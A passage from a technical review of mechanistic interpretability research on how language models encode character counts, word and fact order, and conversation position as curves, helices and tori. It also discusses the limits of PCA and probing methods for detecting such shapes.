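It also isn't clear how common the pattern is. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in several open models, and *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) found heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that line up two curves to track how much of a target length remains. But *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* found one-dimensional curves covered by overlapping features only for ordered quantities that the model could compute locally from the identity of tokens. When the model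 had to combine information from different positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

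## Repeating the character-counting study in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't check the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in it, but they can look for a similar curve in models with public weights. T-Tech did this in February 2026 for GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A month earlier, T-Tech researcher Sinii (2026) had plotted the average hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B in *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold*, a draft that contains no written findings.

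### Which models predict line breaks

T-Tech took 1,000 web documents without line breaks and wrapped them all at 150 characters. Some models merge a line break with neighbouring spaces into one token, so T-Tech counted any token containing a line break as a line break. Accuracy is the share of true line breaks at which the model's most likely next token contains a line break. Predicting breaks in the wrong places does not lower a model's accuracy.

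The GPT-2 models got 12–20% of the breaks right. Pythia's accuracy rose from 36% at 160 million parameters to 64% at 410 million. The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models got 64–78%. Qwen3 got 39% at its smallest size and 61–68% at larger ones.

Size alone can't explain these results, because Pythia-410m did more than three times as well as GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. T-Tech suspects the training data, which is plausible because Pythia's training set includes a lot of source code, email and court opinions, while GPT-2 learned from ordinary web pages. But GPT-2 also uses a learned position table instead of Pythia's rotary encoding, and T-Tech did not train models that differ only in training data or only in position encoding.

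### The curve in the open models

T-Tech trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the number of characters since the last line break. At the layer where the probe did best, T-Tech averaged the hidden states for each count and applied PCA to the averages.

| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Probe R² | Variance in top three components | Line breaks predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
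| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% | 64–75% (all Gemma 3 sizes) |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% | 12–20% (all GPT-2 sizes) |

The models with high probe scores have smooth curves that follow the order of the counts. GPT-2's is less coherent.

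T-Tech notes two differences between the open models and Haiku. The open models' curves are flatter. Three directions hold 94–98% of the variance in every open model except GPT-2, while Haiku's curve needs six to reach 95%. The count also becomes easiest to read in later layers. Haiku has a usable count after two layers, but the best layer in every open model comes after the second.

The test text may explain part of the second difference. Every line was 150 characters wide, so the characters so far and the characters remaining always added up to about 150, and a probe for one was also a probe for the other. Haiku computes the remaining characters later than the count. Gurnee and colleagues avoided confusing the two by using many line widths.

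The probe scores do not reliably indicate how well a model predicts line breaks. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m but little more than half its accuracy. Pythia-160m may represent the count without being able to compare it with the line width. Gemma 3 4B has a low R², although even the weakest Gemma 3 model predicts 64% of the breaks. A linear probe can miss a count that lies on a strongly bent curve, so the low score does not mean the count is absent.

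T-Tech also measured how the curves turn in the plane of the first two principal components. For Llama, 99% of the steps from one count to the next turn in the same direction, compared with 58% for GPT-2. Fitting a constant turning speed gives periods of 154–155 characters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, close to the line width of 150.

This match is weaker evidence of a clock-like code than it seems. Llama's average turn of 1.94° per character totals only about 290° over the line. A simple arch made of the two slowest waves, cos(πx) and cos(2πx), turns 270° around its centre, and the same kind of fit would give it a period of about 170 characters. Any smooth curve over 150 counts could therefore produce a period near 150. T-Tech also reports that some curves turn clockwise and others anticlockwise, but the direction is arbitrary because PCA does not determine which end of an axis is positive.

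Public sparse autoencoders for Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 contain features that respond to the character count. One Llama feature is most active near 62 characters and one Gemma 2 feature near 69. The peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features span almost the whole line. The automatic descriptions of these features often omit their connection to position.

The Llama and Gemma 2 curves barely changed when T-Tech projected the averages onto the subspace spanned by selected features. This is an easier test than the one on Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from the features' activity.

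Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) confirmed T-Tech's measurements in Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, and also changed the model's hidden states, which T-Tech had not done. Their probe did best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86, and three directions held 96.8% of the variance. Removing those three directions at layer 5 raised the average error in the model's predicted line breaks from 7.6 to 22.5 characters in text with 150-character lines. The error rose at every width they tested, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. Llama therefore uses something in this subspace to place line breaks.

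Neither study looked for boundary heads, the heads that align the count with the line width in Haiku. The closest evidence from an open model comes from a related task. Dunefsky and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct lists of random strings of equal length, from 5 to 49 characters, and examined three heads that help it predict where the next string ends. In two of them, the query at each character position was most similar to the key for a string of that length. In the third, the match was shifted towards longer strings. The similarities also showed ringing. The arrangement is the same as in Haiku, but the model is much larger than the Llama that T-Tech studied.

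### A late spiral in Gemma 3 4B

The curve appears at a later layer in Gemma 3 4B than in the other models that have a clear one. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, wrapped passages from *Pride and Prejudice* at widths of 30 to 80 characters and plotted the average state for each character position at six layers. In the early layers, the points lie on a line that is compressed at one end, where later positions are hard to tell apart. At layers 18 and 22 they form a smooth spiral, and by layer 26 the curve has extra grooves. T-Tech's probe, which used different text and a different line width, also did best at layer 18 in this model.

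Individual neurons that respond to a range of counts appear at about the same depth as the spiral. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared them with the features of a transcoder, a sparse dictionary method that approximates a feed-forward layer. At layer 20, seven of the eight clearest count features followed a single neuron's activity, so in this model the ranges along the curve are not just a product of the dictionary method.

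Yet the position subspace has more causal effect in layers 0 to 5, where the plot shows only a line, than in the layers with the spiral. Shabalin and Piotrowski mention this in passing, without giving effect sizes. They add that removing neurons in the later layers still slightly lowers line-break accuracy.

A likely explanation is that later layers build the spiral from the early line. Removing the subspace at layer 3 would then leave every later layer without the count, whereas removing it at layer 20 would affect only the layers that had not yet used it. Early removal can therefore do more damage even if the model also uses the spiral. The early line is compressed as we would expect if the last line break's share of attention shrank with each new token, as the first token's share does in models without position encoding.

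This can't be the full explanation if the final decision depends on the spiral, because removing the spiral should then do serious damage too. Attention heads may already have compared the count with the line width before layer 18, or the model may also store the count in other directions. In either case, the spiral could be mostly a by-product or serve some other purpose.

The early layers might also contain a curve that the plot does not show. If the first few positions after a line break differ sharply from the rest, that difference will dominate the top three principal components, and smaller bends will lie in weaker ones. In GPT-2, heads can depend on directions with little variance. The early removal could also do its damage by deleting a general signal that a new line has just begun. Replacing one count with another at both depths, as Gurnee and colleagues did in Haiku's early layers,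 would help separate these explanations.

In Llama 3.1 8B, layer 5 has both a clear curve and a strong causal effect, so the mismatch does not occur in every model. Still, the mismatch means that the layer with the clearest spiral is not always the best place to look for the mechanism.

### Training Llama toward an ideal helix

If the curve matters, a model with a cleaner curve might place line breaks better. Todd and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B to make its curve cleaner, without any training signal from its predictions.

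They first fitted three probes to the hidden states at layer 5. For a count c, the targets of the probes were

cos(2πc/155), sin(2πc/155) and c/155

Together these are the coordinates of a helix that turns once every 155 characters. Todd and colleagues aligned this ideal helix with the model's own curve and made it slightly larger. They trained a small addition to the weights of layers 0 to 5, leaving the original weights fixed. The training moved the average for each count towards its point on the helix and reduced the scatter of individual tokens around that average. For comparison, they trained an addition of the same size on ordinary next-token prediction.

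The fit is the share of the variation between tokens that the ideal helix explains, for character counts from 20 to 150. The line-break error is how far the model's first predicted break falls from the line width, allowing for the length of the next word. This error is averaged over widths up to 300 characters, although lines in the training text had at most 150.

| Model | Fit to the helix (R²) | Average line-break error |
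|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 characters |
| Trained on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 characters |
| Trained on next-token prediction | 0.73 | 4.6 characters |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error. With at least five earlier lines to show the width, the helix-trained model's error was within 0.4 characters of that of the model trained on predictions. Much of the original model's error came from breaking lines 40 to over 100 characters too early. The helix-trained model broke lines too early more often than the original did, but usually by much less.

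However, a cleaner helix is not necessary for better line breaks. Training on predictions gave the lowest error while hardly improving the fit. Todd and colleagues also tried other targets for the hidden states:

| Target | Average line-break error |
|---|---|
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| The count itself, as a single number | 7.9 |
| Circle without the third coordinate | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
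| The model's own curve, enlarged | 9.0 |
| Ideal helix in three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix in the top three principal components | 13.2 |

Training the model to give the count as a single number gives 90% of the helix's improvement, and even a helix in random directions gives almost half. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from pushing the early layers to compute the count more accurately, with the helix's bends adding a little. The ideal helix hardly helps in the top three principal components, which is harder to explain because removing those directions does so much damage.

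Todd and colleagues also tested whether the cleaner helix itself causes the improvement. They ran the original model and the helix-trained model on the same text, then copied the three helix coordinates at layer 5 from the helix-trained model into the original. The error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Copying the coordinates from the model trained on predictions gave the same result.

One reason is that the original model depends little on these coordinates. Removing them has little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, unlike removing the top three principal components. A researcher can read the count from the directions the probes found, but later layers seem to use mostly other directions to get it.

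Training on the helix can still help because it can only change the three coordinates by changing the weights of the first six layers, which also changes the hidden state in many other directions. Copying the whole hidden state at layer 5 recovers the full improvement, because the training changed no weights after that layer. Copying only the 64 directions in which the two models differ most recovers none of it, and copying 1,024 of the 4,096 directions recovers about two-thirds. By layers 14 to 20, copying 64 directions recovers about two-thirds, so the later layers concentrate the benefit in fewer directions.

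The same study shows such side effects more clearly in another task, with questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Training the circular codes for the starting month and the number of months to add raised accuracy from 36% to 73%. Again, copying those codes into the original model did almost nothing. But the training had also produced a cleaner code, in other directions, for the sum of the two numbers. Copying the average of that code for each sum into the original model raised its accuracy to 61%. Todd and colleagues did not identify a similar intermediate result for line breaks.

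The helix describes longer lines poorly. Including counts up to 300 lowered the fit to 0.18 in the original model and 0.34 in the helix-trained one, because the curve does not make a second turn in these three dimensions. The curve therefore does not keep turning once every 155 characters on longer lines. Yet the helix-trained model also made smaller errors on most lines wider than 150 characters, which again suggests that it had learned to count better in general.

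The training lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.4% to 62.5%, and on a set of school mathematics problems from 52.5% to 49.8%. Training on predictions caused almost no drop.

### Comparing numbers along straight lines

A model can also encode a quantity along a curve but compute with only a single direction of that encoding. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. They found that the hidden states for different numbers lie on a curve, but changing them along a single direction is enough to change the answer.

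The comparison takes place in four steps:

1. At layer 13, the hidden state at each number contains its size along one direction.
2. A head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second, where it lies along a new direction, v₁. The second number lies along v₂, which is nearly at right angles to v₁.
3. The hidden state now contains the sum v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers and f₁ and f₂ mostly rise or fall steadily. Each pair of numbers is a point in a plane, and a straight line separates the pairs in which the first is larger from those in which the second is.
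4. Neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these results into an answer for the whole range.

Suppose the prompt contains 12 and 30, and we replace the value along v₁ with its value from a prompt containing 60 and 30. The model then tends to answer 12. It treats the first number as the larger, but still reads that number from the prompt. Hindupur and colleagues traced the comparison to twelve neurons, six in each layer. Holding these neurons at their original values made such replacements much less effective.

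Qwen's head only copies a number, and the feed-forward layers then make the comparison. No step in Qwen requires rotating one curve onto another. Haiku's boundary heads instead make the comparison inside the attention score. Qwen's method is closer to Haiku's last step, which determines whether the next word fits.

The tasks also require different information. Finding the larger of two numbers requires only their order, which a straight line preserves. A curve helps when heads have to single out particular distances, as Haiku's boundary heads do.

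The study does not test token position or character count, so it is not evidence against the mechanism in Haiku. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to ordered quantities that are not cyclic. They show only that the straight directions are sufficient to change the answer, and the model may have other ways to reach the same answer. They found some of the directions by training them to change the output, which can pick up shortcuts the model does not normally use, although the head and neurons they identified make this less of a concern.

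Character count is also ordered and does not repeat, so the same possibility applies to the open models. In Llama 3.1 8B, two components of the curve rotate with the count and a third rises almost steadily. Removing all three does not show whether the model needs the rotation or only the steady part. This could be tested by changing the count along the steady component alone, or by comparing queries with keys, as Dunefsky and colleagues did in the larger Llama.

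## Counting words and conversation turns, and whether two counters form a torus

Models also need to count units that can span several tokens, such as words and conversation turns. An attention head can't find the previous word by looking back a fixed number of tokens, because some words are one token long and others three or more. In a chat, each token has a turn number and a position within its turn. If a model tracks both, the shape in its hidden states depends on how the two counters combine.

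### Which word in the sentence

Nanda (2023), in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, drew on a finding about the part of GPT-2 small that identifies who receives something in a sentence with two names. Some attention heads in that part signal whether the recipient was the first or the second name. Their signal still works when researchers patch it into a sentence with the names at other token positions, so it seems to be based on a count of names rather than tokens.

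To look for a similar count of words, Nanda gave GPT-2 small a fixed 19-token opening followed by seven random words, each one to three tokens long. A linear probe used the hidden state after layer 3 at a word's last token to predict the word's position among the seven. The random words in the test prompts did not appear in the training prompts.

Later words usually come at later token positions, which GPT-2's position table already supplies. With this design, token position alone would pick the right word about 55% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Nanda did not record the probe's accuracy or balance the token positions, but did compare the guesses at each position separately. The guesses still leaned strongly towards the right word, so the probe was using more than the token position. This lean was clear for the first few words and much weaker for later ones.

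The probe could still have used another clue. If the last token of a word begins with a space, the word is only one token long. At a given token position, a one-token word makes it more likely that many words have already appeared. Nanda lists this problem, and did not test whether GPT-2 uses the directions the probe found.

Nanda's guess at the mechanism resembles the character counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A head might attend strongly to the last full stop or line break, weakly to each token that begins with a space, and to nothing else. With attention scores of 3 and 1, the words' total share of attention after n words is n/(n + 7.4). The second word raises this share by 0.09, but the twenty-first raises it by only 0.01. A model could therefore use this share to identify the third word in a sentence, but not the 98th word in a text.

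Baldwin and Newkirk, in *Probing for Emergent Relative Word Representation in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with ten words and got 75% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The probe's F1 score, which reflects both missed words and false alarms, fell from 0.99 for the first word to 0.48 for the ninth. They also acknowledge the problem with token position.

Baldwin and Newkirk then used ordinary text, dividing words into ten groups of similar size by their position in the sentence. The probe identified the right group 63% of the time in a corpus of mixed American prose and 45% of the time in presidential speeches. In passages with several sentences, the direction for the first group was most active at the start of each sentence, and it did not respond to every full stop in "George R. R. Martin". Token position can't explain this pattern because it doesn't restart with each sentence.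 However, Baldwin and Newkirk show only a few examples.

### Which fact in the list

The causal evidence that models count facts is stronger. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and asked what one person eats. Switching the question from the first fact to the second changes the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Zhou averaged this change over many lists to get a single vector.

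Adding the vector to a question about the first fact of a new list often made the model answer with the second fact, even though the new list used different names and foods. In lists of four facts, such vectors moved the answer to the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did.

The models count facts here, not names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. With such lists, a vector chosen by the order of the facts gave the intended answer in 65% of cases in Qwen, while one chosen by the order of the names never did. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) had already found a low-dimensional subspace that encodes the order in which a text introduces entities, and showed that changing activations in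 that subspace affects which attribute the model assigns to which entity.

Zhou's vectors also span only a few dimensions, and those for later facts lie closer together than those for earlier ones. As with words, the count is most precise near the start. Nothing in these results suggests that the count is cyclic.

### Place within a conversation or a chain of reasoning

A chat is more likely to have a cyclic counter because it alternates between the user and the assistant. A model might represent the place within a round (a user turn and the reply to it) in several ways:

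- as a progress bar, a straight line that jumps back to its start with each new round
- as a pendulum, which moves back and forth along a line
- as a clock, which moves around a circle
- as a switch, which records only whose turn it is.

An experiment on a small 16-layer Llama model compared these possibilities. The model wrote both sides of 50 conversations on different topics, each with five rounds. Each token was assigned a phase, which rose from 0 to 0.5 over the user's turn and from 0.5 to 1 over the reply. One linear probe predicted the phase, and another predicted its sine and cosine.

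The two probes did about equally well in layers 7 to 13, and neither worked after a shuffle that matched hidden states with the wrong tokens. The predicted phase also rose smoothly during the assistant's turns, which a simple switch would not produce. Some pairs of principal components traced a noisy ellipse over each round. The clearest pair was the fifth and seventh components in layer 12. The favoured explanation is a helix, in which one part rises steadily during the round and another rotates.

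However, the similar probe scores are weak evidence for a helix. Most tokens belong to the assistant's turns, which cover only half the circle. Over that half, the cosine rises almost in a straight line, so one of the second probe's two targets is nearly the same as the first probe's target. The ellipses are better evidence, but a model could trace a similar loop with one direction for whose turn it is and another for how far the reply has progressed. If most rounds have similar lengths, a periodic code for token position could also look like a code for the round.

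The experiment included no causal test. One could rotate the hidden state towards the end of a turn and see whether the reply ends sooner, then compare the effect with that of adding an "end of turn" vector.

Research on step-by-step reasoning has come closer to such a test. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes to place tokens in ten stages of a reasoning text, and the probes' predictions closely followed true progress. Rufail, Huang and colleagues, in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, found a curve in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen models that makes one turn over the whole text. Changing how fast the hidden states moved along the curve changed the length of the output. Removing the heads most responsible for the curve made outputs significantly longer.

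When Rufail and colleagues replaced the curve with an ideal helix of constant speed, the reasoning collapsed. They take this to mean that the same directions also contain information about numbers. The experiments show that the subspace affects length, but a single turn of the curve doesn't show that the counter is cyclic, because any quantity that rises steadily from start to finish has its strongest Fourier component at one cycle.

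### What shape two counters should make

Suppose the hidden state contains the sum of two vectors, one for each counter, in separate subspaces. Each pair of counter values then corresponds to a point, and together the points form a surface. Two straight counters give a flat sheet, one straight and one cyclic counter give a cylinder, and two cyclic counters give a torus.

For example, if a model encoded the turn number along a straight line and the place within the turn around a circle, the points for each turn would form a ring, and the rings would stack into a cylinder. The Llama experiment does not test this, because both parts of its helix restart with each round.

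Two counters form a torus only if both return to where they started. If position within a turn follows an open arc, with its end far from its beginning, it doesn't form a loop. Two open arcs give a curved sheet, which we would also expect for character count and line width in Haiku.

The two counters also need separate directions. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied small networks that add two numbers a and b modulo 59, so each input is cyclic and the two vary independently. Let α and β be the angles for a and b. A network that keeps the inputs apart can represent them as

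(cos α, sin α, cos β, sin β)

which is a torus in four dimensions. A network that adds the two vectors in the same plane gets

(cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β)

which fills a flat disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the neurons, these are the only two possibilities in the first layer. In their examples, a network that joined the input vectors end to end formed the torus, with about a quarter of the variance in each of four directions. Two transformers and a network that added the vectors formed the disc, with over 99% of the variance in two directions. Two independent cyclic counters are therefore not enough to guarantee a torus.

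Two circles are also not enough to fill a torus if both follow the same counter, because the points then trace only a curve on its surface, as in the sinusoidal code.

### Testing for a torus

The first step is to vary the two counters independently. If every turn in a chat had exactly 100 tokens, the token position would determine both the turn number and the place within the turn, and a code for token position with a period of 100 could pass for a code for place. Turns of very different lengths avoid this. A researcher could then average the hidden states for each combination, such as the middle of the fourth turn, and check two things:

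1. Does changing one counter while holding the other fixed trace a line, an arc or a closed loop?
2. Does the same change in one counter move the hidden state by the same vector, whatever the value of the other? If so, the two codes simply add up. Zhou's vectors pass a similar test, since they work in lists with different contents.

The next step is to count the holes in the surface using persistent homology, which places a small ball around each point and grows them all. Neighbouring balls first merge into connected pieces. As they grow further, they may form a ring around an empty middle, which counts as a loop until the balls fill it in. Loops that last over a wide range of ball sizes probably belong to the shape, while short-lived ones are usually noise. The same method finds enclosed cavities, such as the space inside a hollow tyre.

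| What the hidden state contains | Shape | Dimensions needed | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two straight counters | Flat sheet | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One straight and one cyclic counter | Cylinder | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two cyclic counters in separate planes | Torus | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Two cyclic counters added in one plane | Filled disc | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One cyclic counter with two frequencies | Closed curve on a torus | 4 | 1 | 0 |

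A torus has two independent loops, one around the ring and one around the tube. *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020) lists two loops and a cavity for the hollow surface, but only one loop and no cavity for a solid ring. Noise can hide the second loop if it scatters individual hidden states enough to fill the tube and make the torus look solid, so it helps to average the states before counting loops.

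Counting loops can't replace the first step. Suppose a model places token position on two circles, with periods of 20 and 21 tokens. Over 420 tokens, the positions pass through all 420 combinations of angles and cover the torus evenly. Persistent homology would find two loops and a cavity, although there is only one counter. With two separate counters, one angle can change while the other stays the same when the text moves forward by one token, whereas here both always advance together.

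### Reports of tori for text position

No published study seems to have shown a torus with two independent loops for text position in a trained language model. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) comes closest in name, reporting "toruses" in XLM-R, a model trained to fill in missing words in 100 languages. The study used text in 88 languages to find the directions that best separate every sixteenth token position. The positions formed curves or spirals in some of these directions and rings in others.

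Chang and colleagues suggest that the rings encode position modulo some window, so that angles give relative position, while the curves give absolute position. Each ring has only one angle, so in the terms used here it is a thick circle and not a torus. Their clearest example shows only two position directions, but a torus made of two circles in separate planes needs four. They did not count loops or change the hidden states. XLM-R also has a learned position table, so the rings may come from waves like those in RoBERTa's table.

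*Hidden Holes* (2024) used persistent homology to count holes in language models' hidden states on natural text and track how complex the states' shapes become during training. This count mixes position with content, so it doesn't show the shape of a particular pair of counters.

Tables are a convenient case because row and column can vary independently. Gurnee and colleagues found a curve for each in Haiku but plotted them separately. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* also analysed them separately, in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B given 2,000 artificial tables. Linear probes identified a token's column with 98–99.6% accuracy and its row with 75–82%. The average hidden states for the columns lay mostly along one direction, and those for the rows along one to four.

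These measurements suggest a flat or gently curved sheet, since neither counter appears to wrap around. Averaging the hidden states for each of that study's 135 row-column combinations would test this directly.

### Tori in arithmetic

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports many tori, but for numbers. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues gave GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B two-digit addition and multiplication problems, such as "23 × 17 =", and examined the hidden state at the equals sign. For each quantity, such as the last digit of the answer, they compared how well a line, a circle, a helix, a torus and other shapes explained the hidden states, penalizing unnecessary flexibility.

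Across 1,457 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing, the best shape was a torus in 230 and a simple circle in 4. In most of the others, it was a helix whose radius changes with the value. The torus was often the best shape for last digits (remainders modulo 10).

But their torus places a single value on two circles with different periods, such as 10 and 5, so the ten digits lie on a single closed loop. As with character counts, the extra circle makes neighbouring values easier to tell apart. If the two circles are the same size, adding the second lowers the cosine similarity of neighbouring digits from 0.81 to 0.56.

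The models may use some of these shapes, since removing the directions that a shape occupied lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points across all shapes. But in 81% of the cases that Kumar and colleagues could judge, the evidence suggested that the shape came from a related quantity. For example, the shape of the answer's last digit could come from the digits the model multiplied to get it.

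The study includes pairs of digits that vary independently, such as the last digits of the two numbers in the problem, and these could form a real torus. But it encodes each pair as a single number, 10 times the first digit plus the second. A torus with a separate circle for each digit would need periods of roughly 100 and 10. The two periods the study fits never differ by more than a factor of six, so it could not have identified such a torus.

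## What the methods for finding these shapes can and cannot show

Like the shape comparison by Kumar and colleagues, other methods can miss things, and some can produce a curve that has little to do with how the model works. This matters most for PCA, because most of the spirals in studies of position first appeared in PCA plots.

### Why PCA turns smooth paths into arcs and spirals

Suppose there is one average vector for each position in a text, and the inner product of two vectors depends only on the distance d between their positions. Write g(d) for that inner product. PCA gives each position a coordinate on each component. If u(t) is the coordinate of position t on one of them, then for every position s

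Σₜ g(|s − t|) u(t) = λ u(s)

where λ is proportional to the variance along the component. (This leaves aside the subtraction of the overall mean, which hardly affects waves.) In other words, if we add up the coordinates of all positions, weighted by their similarity to s, we must get back the coordinate of s times a constant.

A cosine wave has this property. Take u(t) = cos(ωt) and consider the two positions d steps before and after s. Together they contribute

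g(d) [cos(ω(s − d)) + cos(ω(s + d))] = 2 g(d) cos(ωd) cos(ωs)

This is a multiple of cos(ωs) for every d, so the whole sum is too. Near the ends of the text, some pairs lack a member, so the result is only approximate. The best-fitting waves complete a whole number of half-cycles over the text: cos(πx), cos(2πx), cos(3πx) and so on, where x runs from 0 at the first position to 1 at the last.

PCA lists the components with the most variance first, and if similarity falls smoothly with the distance between positions, the slow waves come first. For example, if each vector has an inner product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its immediate neighbours and 0 with all the others, then the variance of a wave with frequency ω is proportional to λ = 1 + cos ω. This is almost 2 for a very slow wave and 0 for one that changes sign at every position.

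The first component is therefore half a cycle and the second a full cycle. Plotted together, they form the arch that several studies found, and adding the third component makes it look like part of a spiral. Like Song and Zhong's theorem about position vectors, the derivation requires only a smooth path, so it applies whether or not the model uses the waves.

### Comparing a curve with a random path

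Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes one random step after another in a space with many more dimensions than steps. The squared distance between two points on its path is, on average, proportional to the number of steps between them, and the principal components are again cosine waves. The random steps contain all frequencies equally. Adding them up shrinks each wave in proportion to its frequency, so the variance of the kth component is proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the kth component's share of the variance is

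6 / (π²k²)

The formula gives 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three components. The first two add up to 76%, though the paper puts them at about 80%. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plots closely matched the predicted curves.

The first three principal components of a random walk hold 83% of its variance, even though the walk has no design. Real position vectors change direction more gradually than a random walk does, so the walk is too weak a baseline. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also give a formula for a walk with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the previous step and adds a random change. If each step keeps 95% of the previous one, three components hold about 97% of the variance of a 150-step walk.

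| Path | Variance in three components | Variance in six components |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 83% | 91% |
| Random walk with momentum, 150 steps | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-2 small's position table | about 90% | – |
| Character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku | – | 95% |
| Character count in open models except GPT-2 | 94–98% | – |

None of the real curves stands out from both random paths. A high share of variance in the first three principal components is therefore weak evidence that a model encodes position as a helix.

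The right random path depends on the claim. If the vectors move steadily in one direction, a random walk with drift is more suitable. Its first component captures the drift, and the others behave like those of an ordinary random walk. If the vectors have nearly constant length, as in GPT-2's table, a walk with a constant pull towards the origin (an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process) is a better choice. In many dimensions, such a walk settles at a fixed distance from the origin and wanders over a sphere. GPT-2 small has 1,024 positions in 768 dimensions, so the formulas do not strictly apply and a simulation would be safer.

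Neighbouring tokens usually share a topic, so their hidden states are similar even without a position code. Averaging over a few dozen texts still leaves a trace of those topics, which drifts smoothly along the text, and PCA turns this drift into waves. This could affect the LLaMA-7B averages that Ning and colleagues took over 64 passages. A more realistic comparison measures the effect using the model's own hidden states. A researcher shifts the position labels in each text by a different random amount, moves labels that run past the end back to the start, and repeats the analysis. The new averages keep most of the smooth drift but lose any consistent link to position.

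PCA can distinguish a real circle from a smooth random path in two ways. A circle produces two components with the same period and similar variance, a quarter of a cycle apart, whereas each component of a random path has a different period. A circle's period also stays the same when the researcher analyses a longer or shorter stretch of text, while the waves of a random path stretch or shrink to fit the text. Llama 3.1 8B's curve for character count fails the second test in the three dimensions that Todd and colleagues examined, because it made no second turn when they doubled the range of counts.

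### What probes assume

A linear probe can fit a semicircle almost as well as a straight line, so a high R² does not show whether the vectors curve. A circular probe tests for a circle directly, using a linear map to predict the sine and cosine of an angle. The researcher chooses in advance how many steps make a full turn.

A circular probe can miss information that the model stores in some other shape. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to three digits. Some of these models read and wrote every number as a single token. Circular probes could not recover the answer's digits from their hidden state at the equals sign, although the models examined got 85% of the sums right. Baeumel and colleagues infer that these models do not store the digits on circles.

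A circular probe can also succeed when the model doesn't arrange the counts in a circle. If a model gave each of 150 character counts its own direction, a linear map could send the 150 vectors to any targets, including points on a circle with any period. Testing the probe on new texts would not reveal this, because they contain the same counts. A better test is to leave some counts out of training, since the probe would have learned nothing about their directions and would fail on them. But any smooth curve passes this test when the period is long, so a stricter version leaves out every count in one full turn of the circle.

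A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer, can follow a curve of any shape, but it may compute the answer from other information in the hidden state. In another group of models that Baeumel and colleagues studied, each number to be added was a single token, but the models produced the answer one digit at a time, starting with the ones digit. At the equals sign, these models need only the ones digit. In the last layer, linear probes for the tens digit were right 12% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But probes with a hidden layer of 64 units predicted the tens and hundreds digits better than chance in the second and third of the four layers.

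Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the flexible probe was partly doing the addition itself, because the effect disappeared in the last layer and the linear probe never showed it. They also have evidence that the linear probe can detect information that is present. When they trained models to write the hundreds digit first, so that the first digit depended on carries from later ones, the linear probe's accuracy for the second digit rose from 12% to 69%.

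Their explanation is plausible, but a gap between the two kinds of probe can also mean that the model stores a digit in a form that a linear probe can't read. They suggest this for the units digit in the models that write whole numbers. Training the same flexible probe on only the vectors of the two input numbers could separate the two explanations. If it does equally well, its success with the hidden state is no evidence that the model has computed the answer. For character count, the equivalent control would give the probe the lengths of the recent tokens, which it could add up.

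### How sparse features cut up a curve

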